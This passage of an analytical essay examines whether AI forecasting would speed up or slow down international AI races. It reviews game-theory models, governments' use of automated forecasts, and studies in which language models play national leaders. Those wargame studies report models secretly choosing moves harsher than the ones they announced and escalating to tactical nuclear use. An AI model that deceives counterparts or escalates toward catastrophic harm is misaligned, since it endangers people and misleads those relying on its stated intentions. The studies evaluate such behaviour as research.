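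Delay can be harmful in a blockade, when a government may have only hours or days to respond. It matters much less in most AI race decisions. A government choosing whether to fund a national AI programme has months, so it can take a week to find out how a forecast was made.

Two other problems that emerged at the workshop could affect an AI race. A system's built-in assumptions tend to reflect those of its developers, so if the defence ministry owns the best system, its view may gain influence over the diplomats' view. And when the experts learned that China might have handed some decisions to an AI, they found China's intentions harder to read, since an aggressive move could be deliberate or a malfunction. Chivvis and Kavanagh cite a separate experiment in which people were more willing to retaliate when an adversary's AI-enabled weapon killed Americans by accident than when only a human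 operator was involved.

### When language models play the leaders

Some of the scenarios that reach officials may come from games in which language models play the states. Rivera and colleagues ran early games of this kind in 2024, using invented countries. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of the models in those games escalated, some fell into arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The escalation was sudden and followed no reliable pattern. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with human experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices shifted when the researchers changed the scenario.

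Models sometimes escalate less than people. In a Taiwan Strait game described in the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024), the human team kept escalating, while the AI made defensive moves aimed at limiting the confrontation.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports the most alarming results. Payne had three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. They played 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played itself once.

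On every turn, both players assessed the situation and predicted each other's next move. They then announced what they intended to do and secretly chose what they would actually do. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both moves took effect at the same time.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games (95%), and 16 games (76%) reached threats of a strategic nuclear strike. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because a rule that simulated accidents raised its chosen move to the highest level. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing badly.

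Deadlines seemed to affect GPT-5.2's play a great deal. In games without one, it was cautious and lost all four of its matches against the other models. In games with a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons every time and won six of eight. Payne acknowledges that the deadline games also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain the whole change.

The rules rewarded escalation too. Whichever side chose the more extreme move gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two moves, and a big enough lead won the game. In a real crisis, a government that uses a nuclear weapon doesn't automatically gain territory, and may lose its allies or its capital. Payne also gave the leaders personalities and motives that encouraged them to keep escalating. One leader was obsessed with credibility, and the other was unpredictable and tolerant of risk. In some scenarios, Payne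 told a player that its opportunity might not come again.

Jensen and colleagues got a very different result by asking single questions. They gave eight models 151 crises and policy choices written by experts, varied the country and the wording, and asked each resulting question five times, for about 380,000 answers in all. In the scenarios about escalation, using nuclear weapons made up less than 2% of each model's answers, and threatening to use them made up 8% to 22%, depending on the model.

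Part of the difference arises because Payne counted whole games, which averaged about 16 turns with two players, or roughly 31 choices. If each choice had a 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, and the choices were independent, about 47% of games would include at least one strike, which is still only half of Payne's 95%. Different models can't explain all of the rest, because GPT-5.2 was in both studies and used tactical nuclear weapons in 64% of its games for Payne, but almost never in answer to Jensen and colleagues' questions. The rules, the personalities and the pressure of an opponent who keeps escalating probably account for much of the gap.

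### A simulated rival has the model's habits

These results matter for forecasting because a ministry could report the share of simulated rivals that speed up AI development as the probability that the real rival will. With 1,000 runs, the sampling error is at most about three percentage points. But if the model acts more aggressively or cautiously than the real rival would, another 1,000 runs won't correct that bias.

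The two studies show how far the answer can move when a designer changes one part of the set-up.

| Change | Measure | Lower result | Higher result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Share of escalation answers that threaten or use nuclear weapons | 8% (ERNIE) | 23% (GLM) |
| The country it advises | The same, averaged over eight models | 10% (United States) | 31% (North Korea) |
| The model | Share of arms control answers that refuse to cooperate | 41% (ERNIE) | 72% (GLM) |
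| The scenario | Share of GPT-5.2's games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | 17% (no deadline) | 100% (deadline) |

The first three rows come from Jensen and colleagues and the last from Payne. The difference between countries isn't necessarily an error, since real governments have different nuclear doctrines, and the models' answers sometimes cited them. In one small follow-up, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. The difference between models is harder to defend. A ministry that used this kind of game to estimate whether a rival would accept limits on AI might get 28% from GLM and 59% from ERNIE for the same rival.

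The same model can also give different answers to the same question. All five answers matched for only 43% of the escalation questions. For 24% of these questions, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

Consistent answers aren't necessarily realistic either. When Jensen and colleagues asked whether a country should seek nuclear weapons, the models' answer was no at least 99% of the time, with no significant difference between the countries being advised. A forecast based on those answers would give almost no chance of any government trying to build a bomb, yet nine states have nuclear weapons. The answers may have been sensible advice, but the question didn't ask for a prediction of what leaders will do.

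The options offered also affect the models' answers. The original arms control questions allowed only cooperation or refusal. When the researchers added "none of the above" to a sample of them, the models chose it in 14 of 24 answers, and each time they proposed cooperation with conditions. A simulated AI race that offers only "sprint" and "hold back" could miss the same kind of answer, such as an offer to slow down if inspectors can visit the other side's data centres.

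### Playing a leader and predicting one

A language model that escalates in a game may still forecast real governments' behavior sensibly. In the game, it looks for a move that suits its character and might win, but a forecast requires estimating how often real governments make such a move, and the model can start from the base rate.

The evidence so far suggests that the two habits can even point in opposite directions. Payne's models escalated in nearly every game. But the models in the Middle East study at first expected the crisis to end quickly. A ministry that assumed AI is "hawkish" because of the games, and corrected the forecasts downwards, would have made them worse. (The two studies used different models, so this is only a hint.)

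Payne's games offer a closer comparison, because the same model had to forecast its opponent's move before choosing its own. The forecasts were often fairly good in games without a deadline. On a ladder that ran up to 1,000, Claude's were off by an average of 85 points and Gemini's by 149. GPT-5.2, the most restrained player in those games, tended to overestimate others' restraint. Payne thinks it projected its own reasoning onto its opponents and mistook Claude's deliberate strategy of going further than it had announced for poor self-control. If he is right, the way a model plays can also affect its forecasts.

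Some forecasts in the deadline games were badly wrong, though one was closer than Payne makes it sound. Gemini noted that GPT-5.2's repeated bluffs might hide preparations for a real strike, but predicted only a nuclear threat. GPT-5.2 then chose a "final nuclear warning", which was fairly close to that prediction, and the game's accident rule escalated it to all-out nuclear war.

The games also give mixed support to Holmes and Wheeler's hope that AI could help leaders recognise each other's fears. In one game, Claude wrote that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for an attack, and it chose to de-escalate. In another, it recognised that the two sides were in a dangerous spiral but launched a large nuclear campaign anyway, because it reasoned that backing down would encourage every other rival. A leader who asked for an analysis would have received a thoughtful warning both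 times, but opposite recommendations if they had also asked what to do next.

None of these studies had the same model both play a government and forecast that government's behaviour in the same real crisis. Researchers could do this fairly cheaply with events that happen after a model's training ends. They would have the model play the leader repeatedly and record how often it chose each option, then separately ask it for the probability of each. They could then compare both sets of numbers with what the government did. Until someone does this, a ministry has no good reason to treat the share of simulated leaders who sprint as the probability that a real one will.

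Simulations may still help officials find possibilities that nobody had considered. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that AI will affect nuclear strategy mainly by helping people think differently about escalation and bargaining. For example, a game in which a rival responds to export controls by offering inspections could be worth an official's time even if that happened only once in 1,000 games.

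## Would more accurate forecasts slow an AI race or speed it up?

An accurate forecast can calm a race by removing an unfounded fear. Albert Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. It can also start a race by revealing a real threat. President Eisenhower gave the American satellite project a low priority while his government underestimated Soviet progress. He raised its priority after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, and the first American satellite was in orbit four months later.

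Both examples come from *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), one of several papers that model such races mathematically. In each model, a few players with specified knowledge choose between speed and safety. None of the models includes a forecaster. But a reliable forecast gives a government extra knowledge, so comparing better-informed players with less-informed ones gives some idea of what better forecasts would do. Most of these models concern knowledge of a rival's capabilities. Only a few concern its intentions, and they point to different conclusions.

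### Knowing how strong the rival is

The best-known model of an AI race is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Each team has a fixed capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 70% chance of a working AI and a 30% chance of a disaster that hurts everyone. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. When μ is high, winning depends more on capability than on reducing safety.

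The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 1, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| μ = 1, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| μ = 3, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 8% | 16% |
| μ = 3, enmity 1 | 0% | 15% | 30% |

If both governments get accurate forecasts of each other's capability, the last column applies instead of the middle one. The chance of disaster then roughly doubles when μ is 3, but falls when μ is 1 and enmity is moderate.

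A team that knows only its own capability plays safe if it is strong, because it will probably win anyway, and takes risks if it is weak. The winner has therefore taken risks only when both teams are weak. Once the teams know each other's capability, the danger comes from close races, however strong the teams are. If μ is high, close races are much more common than races between two weak teams. The abstract's claim that the danger grows the more teams know is too strong, because the paper reports the exception in the top row.

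Emery-Xu and colleagues drop the assumption that the best score always wins. In their model of two states, a state with a lead of d wins with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−m × d)),

where e is the mathematical constant and m is the "decisiveness" of the race. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins 52% of the time if m is 1, 65% if m is 6 and 95% if m is 30. In the paper's main example, knowing the rival's capability makes disaster more likely only when m is above about 6. Below that, luck matters enough that cutting corners gains a state little, even in a close race, and a state that learns it is far behind has less reason to gamble.

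They sort four historical cases by how wide the gap between rivals was and whether the rivals knew it. The space race is their example of a close and public race that became risky. Most countries without nuclear weapons know they are far behind and have stayed out of the race. South Africa built its bombs in secret, which kept its rivals from responding.

The fourth case, the missile gap, doesn't really fit the models. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat the United States as a state that raced because it thought it was behind and couldn't see the Soviet programme. But spy satellites later showed that the United States was ahead. Its estimate was wrong, whereas the players in these models never have wrong estimates. They may not know a rival's capability, but they know exactly how likely each level is. The models therefore compare uncertainty with knowledge and leave out the case in which a forecast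 corrects a mistake, which is the kind of help Einstein had in mind. They also leave out the case in which one government has a much better forecasting system than the other.

Mistakes about AI capabilities are likely. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so rivals may disagree about who is ahead. Two states could go to war because each expects to win. Accurate forecasts would make that less likely, and Emery-Xu and colleagues note that better information usually reduces risk in models of ordinary arms races. But a forecast that reduces the risk of war could also increase the risk of an AI accident.

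The effect of a forecast may also depend on how hostile the rivals are. In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a state that is behind doesn't use a risky technology before catching up if it isn't very capable or if the rivals are only moderately hostile. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, related work by the same team found that a wide gap lowers the risk between mildly hostile rivals and raises it between very hostile ones. A forecast that a state is far behind could therefore lead it to give up or to take desperate risks.

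### Knowing how the technology will turn out

Forecasts also cover the technology itself, such as whether superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) is possible and how reliably more effort would produce it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that some uncertainty about these questions helps states pause.

In the model, two states each choose to race or to pause. Humanity has a 15% chance of losing control of the AI if a racing state wins, and no chance if a pausing state wins. C is the harm from losing control, on a scale where the benefit of winning safely is 1. σ sets how much luck affects who wins. When two states are equally capable and only one races, the racing state wins 82% of the time if σ is 0.1 and 68% of the time if σ is 0.2.

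If the loser of the race gets nothing, their formulas give these results for equally capable states:

| Best choice | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Race, whatever the rival does | C below 1.6 | C below 0.8 |
| Do the same as the rival | C from 1.6 to 8.9 | C from 0.8 to 2.2 |
| Pause, whatever the rival does | C above 8.9 | C above 2.2 |

Suppose both governments think losing control would be as bad as winning would be good (C = 1). A joint pause can hold when σ is 0.2, because neither gains by breaking it, but both race when σ is 0.1. A forecast that made the winner easier to predict could therefore end a pause that would otherwise have lasted.

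Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all, but in their equations one of the two states always wins, so σ only measures how unpredictable the winner is. This makes it the inverse of decisiveness in the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, so the two papers largely describe the same mechanism and shouldn't count as independent findings. A "pause" in Roussel and colleagues' model is a race run with full precautions, since someone still wins it. They only conjecture that uncertainty about the capability gap would help too.

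The history of the atomic bomb offers some support for the idea that better forecasts can speed up a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for American officials to forecast how long the work would take, and they greatly increased its funding. But the United States had also entered the war by then, so it is hard to say how much of the increase was due to the forecasts.

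### Warnings that give away progress

A government can also learn about a rival's capability from something published for another purpose. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models an AI laboratory that finds proof of a dangerous capability in its own system. The laboratory can publish a warning so that others can protect themselves. A rival can guess from the warning how advanced the laboratory is, because advanced laboratories find dangers more often.

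In Ding's numerical example, 70% of laboratories that find such a danger are advanced. After a warning, the rival speeds up if it puts the chance that the laboratory is advanced above 60%, and is indifferent at 60%. If every laboratory published its findings, the rival would speed up after every warning. Advanced laboratories have the most to lose from this, so only 18% of them publish, compared with 28% of the others. This lowers the rival's estimate after a warning to 60%, and the rival speeds up after 61% of warnings.

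| | Standard reward for publishing | Higher reward | Standard reward, with a confidential channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public warnings after which the rival speeds up | 61% | 100% | 8% |
| Change in the chance of an accident, in percentage points | −0.02 | +0.08 | −0.16 |

The warnings still do some good in the first column because people use them to fix the problem. A higher reward leads to more warnings but also to more racing, which does more harm than the warnings do good. The confidential channel helps because it lets advanced laboratories warn the people who need to know without alerting the rival.

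This result concerns capabilities, and the players in the model are companies. It matters for forecasting because the rival is an ideal forecaster, which infers exactly as much from a warning as the evidence supports. A less skilful rival that took the warning at face value would have kept to its planned pace, and advanced laboratories would have had less reason to hide their findings. AI forecasters that search every safety report for signs of progress could therefore speed up a race and make safety reports rarer.

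Ding mentions one real case of a company responding to signs of progress elsewhere. OpenAI reported that it started a special effort on the Navier–Stokes problem within days of hearing rumours that someone else had made a breakthrough. The case involved no safety warning, but it shows how quickly a laboratory can react to weak evidence.

### Knowing whether the rival would stop

A forecast of a rival's intentions is useful only if a government's best choice depends on what the rival will do. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models a state's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. Under that model, slowing down always reduces a state's security, so even a perfect forecast of the rival's plans wouldn't change its best choice. But this measure of security leaves out the harm from an AI disaster, which is the main reason a state might want to slow down.

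Roussel and colleagues include that harm, and in the middle row of their table each state wants to do the same as its rival. Their formulas also show how sure a state needs to be. Take σ = 0.2 and C = 1.1. If the rival pauses, pausing is better than racing by 0.035. If the rival races, pausing is worse by 0.051. Pausing is therefore the better bet as long as the chance that the rival will race is below

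0.035 / (0.035 + 0.051) ≈ 40%.

The threshold is 19% if C is 0.9 and 70% if C is 1.5. If C is 1.1, two governments that both want to pause would race needlessly if each thought there was a 50% chance that the other would race. Accurate forecasts of each other's intentions would prevent this.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) is the closest formal study of intentions. In its model, two companies keep improving a technology, and each can stop for good at any time. While either continues, a disaster could end both companies' profits. The danger is high enough that each would stop if the other did, but each knows that its rival may be one that never stops.

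What happens depends on trust, meaning the chance each company gives that the other is willing to stop. The paper includes an example with specific numbers. If a company takes two units of time on average to notice that its rival has stopped, the formulas give three ranges:

- With trust below about 9%, both companies always race until disaster.
- With trust between 9% and 17%, they may both stop at once or both race for ever, and either outcome is stable.
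- With trust above 17%, two willing companies may still race for ever, but the chance of this falls quickly. At 50% trust, it is at most about 4%.

These thresholds are low because the example assumes extreme danger, with a disaster after one unit of time on average if the race continues. They aren't estimates for the United States and China, although Fudenberg and Koh say the model may apply to countries too.

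A government that improved its monitoring only a little could make a race more likely. At 8% trust, two companies can stop together if news of a stop takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive. If it takes between 0.6 and 2.3 units, both always race, because each would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped than stop first. If the news arrives faster still, stopping becomes possible again, since a company that stops first can expect a willing rival to follow almost immediately.

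*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models companies that can change how fast they develop AI at any time, while safety research advances steadily. If the danger is high enough, self-interest alone can keep the companies from getting too far ahead of safety research. Restraint is harder if a company can hide its most advanced systems until release, because it can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. Accurate forecasts of hidden capabilities would make restraint easier in this model.

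That seems to contradict *Racing to the Precipice*, where knowing a rival's capability often raises the risk. The results differ because Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman let each team choose only once, so a team can use that knowledge only to decide how hard to race. Companies that can respond to each other also use it to check whether a rival is still holding back. An AI race that lasts for years looks more like this repeated interaction. But if one side came close to a breakthrough that could settle the race, its rival might have only one decision left, and the single-choice model would describe that moment better.

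### A forecast that makes itself true

All these models assume that knowledge is correct. A wrong forecast can also become correct because governments act on it. The following example uses invented numbers and the 40% threshold from the calculation above.

1. States A and B are both cautious. Each thinks there is a 30% chance that the other is set on racing, and each will speed up if that estimate goes above 40%. For now, both hold back.
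2. A's forecasting system wrongly gives an 80% chance that B will speed up. A believes it and speeds up.
3. B notices. It judges that a state set on racing is three times as likely to speed up as one that isn't. B's odds rise from 0.43 to 1.29, so its estimate rises from 30% to 56%.
4. B speeds up too.

The forecast has come true, and its Brier score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, which is very good. Now suppose the system had forecast 20%. A would have held back, B would have seen nothing alarming, and neither would have raced. The Brier score would still have been (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04, even though the first forecast caused a race and the second did not.

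More data wouldn't expose the problem. Suppose a system used no information about a hundred pairs of states like A and B, and forecast either 80% or 20% at random for each pair. Every pair would act as predicted. The system's average Brier score, where lower is better, would be 0.04, compared with 0.25 for someone who always says 50%. If its developers adjusted its forecasts to match past outcomes, as many do, they would see that events given 80% always happened and would move those forecasts closer to 100%.

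A useful warning can also score badly. If the 80% forecast had led A to call B and agree on a joint pause, the predicted event would not have happened, and the forecast's Brier score would have been 0.64.

For these two states, a forecast that both will race and a forecast that both will hold back would each come true if both governments believed it. Greater accuracy therefore doesn't help them avoid a race, which would be a disaster. A would have needed a causal forecast of what B would do if A held back.

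The loop depends on B's reaction. B would have held back if it had judged that a state set on racing was less than about 1.6 times as likely to speed up as a state that was not. It might well have concluded this if it had known that A was acting on a frightening forecast, since a frightened state speeds up too.

Some evidence suggests that people respond to a rival in this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people played a simple AI race in pairs. In each round, a player chose safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps but raised their own risk of a setback at the end. Players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so, with odds about 1.8 times as high in one of the fuller statistical models.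 Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks.

The researchers hadn't planned these comparisons. The effects they had planned to test didn't appear, and players chose unsafe development about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%. The results are therefore suggestive at best. The players also saw what their opponents actually did, so the experiment supports B's step in the example better than A's, which was a response to a forecast.

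### Accurate beliefs are not always enough

Two governments may still race even if each knows exactly how capable the other is and what it wants today. In a 1995 article about war, the political scientist James Fearon explained that two rational states can fail to reach a deal both would prefer to fighting because each has private information and reasons to misrepresent it. They can also fail because both know that one of them would later have a reason to break the deal, which is called the commitment problem. Forecasts can reduce the uncertainty about private information, but they can't make a deal binding.

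Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, apply this to a future in which the United States gets powerful AI well before anyone else. Its rivals might fear that it would use the lead to threaten their survival. Even if American leaders sincerely promised not to, a penalty large enough to make them keep the promise today might not deter them once their country had overwhelming power. Their intentions could also change, or other people could replace them.

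Suppose a rival knows that the current American government would never abuse such a lead, but each change of government has a 15% chance of bringing in leaders who would. After three changes, the chance that at least one government would have abused it is 1 − 0.85³, or about 39%. The rival's fear would then rest on an accurate forecast, and learning more about the current president's intentions would not reduce it.

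Uncertainty can make a promise of restraint easier to believe. Patell and Guest point out that a rival may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, and that the United States would use it to threaten others. If the rival gives each of these a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, it sees a 12.5% chance that all three are true. If an accurate forecast then showed that the advantage was possible and that the United States was about to get it, that chance would rise to 50%, although American intentions hadn't changed. If the forecast showed that no such advantage was possible, the rival should no longer fear being threatened with one.

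Players in simulated AI races run into the same difficulty. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games in which participants played governments and AI companies. Even when the players agreed to slow down, trust was hard to establish and deception was common. The losing side often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI. These findings are the recollections of the three people who ran the games, not measurements, and the players didn't face the real consequences of their choices. Still, better forecasts of the other side's AI wouldn't have removed the reasons to cheat.

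Some agreements need less trust because both sides gain by keeping them. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, model a deal in which the lagging state gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards of being ahead are high, the deal can prevent a race only if the gap between the two states is moderate. Accurate forecasts of capability would help both governments judge whether such a deal could last.

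### When forecasts slow a race and when they speed it up

The effect of an accurate forecast depends on what it reveals and on what the governments can do about it.

| What the governments learn | Likely to slow the race if | Likely to speed it up if |
|---|---|---|
| How capable each side is | The gap is wide and hostility is moderate, or they had overestimated each other | The race is close and a small lead would decide it |
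| How the technology will develop | A lead would bring no decisive advantage, or luck would still matter a lot | More effort would reliably bring victory |
| Whether the rival has slowed down | They can respond quickly and hidden systems don't stay hidden for long | Each waits for the other to stop first |
| What the rival would do if they held back | It would hold back too, and would still have reason to do so later | It would race anyway, or could not be held to a promise |

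Knowledge of capabilities can therefore push a race either way, even when perfectly accurate. Knowledge of intentions is more likely to help when both governments would prefer to pause together. Rendall and colleagues argue that China doesn't yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, an accurate forecast of Chinese intentions should make racing less attractive to American leaders, provided they would rather avoid a race and believe China's restraint would last.

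Outsiders can estimate computing power from satellite images, but nobody has shown that a machine can reliably judge what a foreign leadership intends. As forecasting improves, governments will probably learn more about each other's capabilities before they learn much more about each other's intentions. If they discover that the race is close but still have little evidence that the other side would stop, better forecasts are more likely to speed the race up than to slow it down.

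## How could a government use these forecasts without being misled?

A forecast can speed up a race only if officials act on it. It is hard to tell how officials use automated forecasts now, because much of the work is secret and some of the boldest public claims come from companies that sell the systems.

### Who uses them, and for what

Most of the AI that American intelligence agencies discuss in public doesn't forecast anything. Bajak (2024) reports in *U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT* that in 2024 thousands of analysts across the 18 agencies were using Osiris, a CIA system that summarises open-source material and answers questions about it. Nand Mulchandani, the CIA's first chief technology officer, thought people should treat generative AI like a "crazy, drunk friend", who can be insightful but also makes things up. He wouldn't say whether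 the CIA used generative AI for anything major on classified networks, so the agencies may do more forecasting with AI than they disclose.

*Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (2026) describes a tournament that IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm, funded in 2010 to find the best ways of collecting and combining people's probability estimates.

The clearest public case of automated predictions in use is Raven Sentry, an American military system in Afghanistan that predicted Taliban attacks with 70% accuracy by October 2020. According to The Decoder, Colonel Spahr said this was about as good as human analysts but much faster. The accuracy figure is less informative than how analysts used the predictions, because it means little without the base rate of attacks and the number of false alarms. Analysts used the predictions to direct spy satellites and the interception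 of communications, so a false alarm used up some satellite time, and the satellite could show that the alarm was false.

Bajak reported a much bolder claim, that Rhombus Power, a Silicon Valley contractor, predicted Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine four months ahead with 80% certainty for an unnamed US government client. The company's chief executive gave his own account of the warning to The National (2023). A 2025 think-tank report called the prediction "reportedly accurate", citing Bajak's article. None of the three publications includes confirmation from the client.

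If the forecast was real, it came in about late October 2021. By early November, William Burns, then CIA director, was in Moscow telling Vladimir Putin that the United States believed Russia was preparing to invade, according to an account in the Taipei Times (2026). The public warnings that Parakilas (2022) describes in *Ukraine* came in January and February, when Russian troops had massed near the border. Rhombus's forecast looks months ahead of the government's public warnings but only days ahead of what officials were saying in private.

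One correct forecast is weak evidence that a system is reliable if its other forecasts are secret. Suppose a poor system forecasts an 80% chance for each of ten independent events whose true chance is 20%. The probability that at least one of them happens is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%, so the system's seller will very probably have a success to advertise. A government should ask for all of the system's forecasts, with the date of each.

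### What the strategic warning report recommends

The report that repeated the Rhombus claim, *Applying AI to Strategic Warning*, is otherwise fairly sceptical. Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy (2025) wrote it for the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, and Britain's Alan Turing Institute. After interviewing officials, academics and companies, they found that no AI system could reliably predict geopolitical flashpoints. They blamed scarce and inconsistent data, and the difficulty of modelling individual leaders, whose choices are hard to predict even with good classified intelligence.

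The report sorts existing models by how far ahead they look. Country instability scores cover years, forecasts of the outcome of an expected event, such as an election, cover weeks or months, and predictions of where an event will happen cover days or weeks. The long-range scores are often the least informative because policymakers already know, for example, that Niger is less stable than Denmark.

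AI forecasters have improved a great deal since April 2025, but matching top humans in forecasting contests doesn't show that they can predict flashpoints reliably. The contests include few flashpoints, and top humans don't predict them reliably either.

Balakrishnan and colleagues recommend a three-phase programme in which Britain and the United States would first collect better data, then run many separate models, and eventually build a single simulation. In the second phase, contractors would build large models from open sources, while government models would use secret data on groups and top-secret data on individuals. Analysts would compare the results and treat each result as a data point, not as finished intelligence. Balakrishnan and colleagues estimate that this phase would need about 1,200 to 1,300 people and $240–460 million a year.

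Two details of the plan are risky. To check the models, the report suggests asking whether they could have predicted Pearl Harbor or the attacks of 11 September 2001 from what analysts knew beforehand. A language model's training data covers both, and a test made up only of disasters can't measure false alarms, though the report does suggest including conflicts that never broke out in the later simulation. The report also repeats the view that models in the second phase needn't be accurate as long as they make analysts think. That is fine for a tool that suggests possibilities but dangerous for one that produces a percentage, because officials will use the percentage.

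### Do people improve on the machine?

The report recommends that people validate the machines' output, and the officials Bajak quotes insist that AI won't replace analysts. Human review keeps someone accountable, but its effect on accuracy depends on how accurate the reviewer and the machine are and whether they make the same mistakes.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, tested a procedure in which a person and a machine each answer yes or no without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, that answer stands; otherwise, a second person decides.

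The procedure was about 10 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote of three people on 52 geopolitical questions from a US-funded competition, and about 4.5 points more accurate on 422 ForecastBench cases. It needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgements across the study's six datasets, which also covered subjects such as skin cancer. However, the machine alone was more accurate than the procedure in every dataset.

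The arithmetic explains when people help. If each person is right with probability h and the machine with probability m, and their errors are independent, the procedure is right with probability

hm + h²(1 − m) + hm(1 − h).

The combined forecast is right when the first person and the machine are both right, or when they disagree and the second person settles the disagreement correctly. If each person is right 70% of the time and the machine 80%, the combined forecast is right 82.6% of the time, which is better than either alone. If the machine is right 90% of the time, the combined figure is 86.8%, which is worse than the machine alone. Adding people stops helping once the machine's accuracy passes about 84%, or sooner if people and machines tend to make the same mistakes.

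The people in both forecasting datasets were online recruits, not superforecasters or intelligence analysts, so experts might add more. The procedure also turns each probability into a yes or no, which discards the difference between a forecast of 55% and one of 95%.

A forecast can be less accurate than another and still improve it when the two are combined. Suppose a market gives 70% to each of 40 events. A language model gives 50% to 20 of them, of which 13 happen, and 90% to the other 20, of which 15 happen. The model is right about which group is more likely than the market price implies and which is less likely, but it overstates the difference. Its Brier score, where lower is better, is therefore 0.23 against the market's 0.21. Moving the market price a quarter of the way towards the model's forecasts gives 65% and 75%, which match the outcomes, and improves the score to 0.2075.

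In *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026) compared four language models, which had no search tools, with existing forecasts from markets, crowds and statistical methods on 4,974 settled questions. The best model's Brier score was 25% worse than that of the existing forecasts, but adding the models to those forecasts improved them by 3.35%, with a 95% interval of 1.8% to 4.9%.

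The gain depended on how much information the existing forecast contained. On Polymarket, a large prediction market, it was close to zero. In the quarter of markets and crowds with the fewest participants, the method moved the forecast about 20% of the way towards the models, compared with 3% in the busiest quarter. In the paper's example, the market gives a 70% chance of an interest rate cut and a model's forecast is 55%. Those weights would produce a combined forecast of about 67% in the quarter with the fewest participants and 69.6% in the busiest.

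A later test on 1,173 questions gave a gain of similar size, but its interval included zero. The study also measured only accuracy, so it doesn't establish that anyone would make better decisions.

Tiwari and colleagues could set the weights because they knew how thousands of earlier questions had turned out. An official who doesn't know how good the AI is faces a harder problem, which Byun and Wilder (2026) analyse in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*. They ask when a person can be certain of gaining from an AI's forecasts, whatever its true quality within some range. If the person's errors and the AI's tend to go in opposite directions, a small adjustment towards the AI is safe. If the errors tend to go the same way, the person can be sure of a gain only if

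γ < δ × n.

Here γ is the largest overlap between the two sets of errors that the official thinks possible, δ is the weakest relationship between the AI's forecasts and the truth that the official is willing to assume, and n is the share of variation in the person's judgement that is noise. A skilled analyst has a small n, so even a little overlap rules out a guaranteed gain.

Byun and Wilder found that people and language models tended to err in the same direction on the forecasting and social science data they examined. Telling a model to look for factors others might have missed reduced the overlap but didn't reliably remove it. Their standard is strict, since a government might accept a combination of human and model forecasts that helps on average. But hardly any questions about a rival's secret AI programme have been settled, so it would be difficult to learn whether a combination helps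 on average there.

There is less evidence on people who forecast with an AI assistant. *Programming Prescience* (2026), a study of people who build forecasting bots, cites an experiment in which people forecast better with access to an AI than without one. That comparison doesn't show whether they also beat the AI working alone. Berger and colleagues cite a review that found people and AI together often do worse than the better of the two working alone.

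### Safeguards for particular failures

A good average can hide poor results on the subject that matters, so a government should keep a separate record for each type of question. Tiwari and colleagues offer a sensible rule for small samples, which gives the record on a particular type a weight of n/(n + 50), where n is the number of settled questions, and gives the overall record the rest. After ten settled questions on Chinese AI policy, five-sixths of the judgement would still rest on other subjects, and officials should see that fraction beside the forecast. *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* cites a review which found that, among human forecasters too, past accuracy is the best guide to future accuracy and tests of expertise are among the weakest. The record should also flag forecasts the government acted on, since its action may have made them come true or prevented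 them from doing so.

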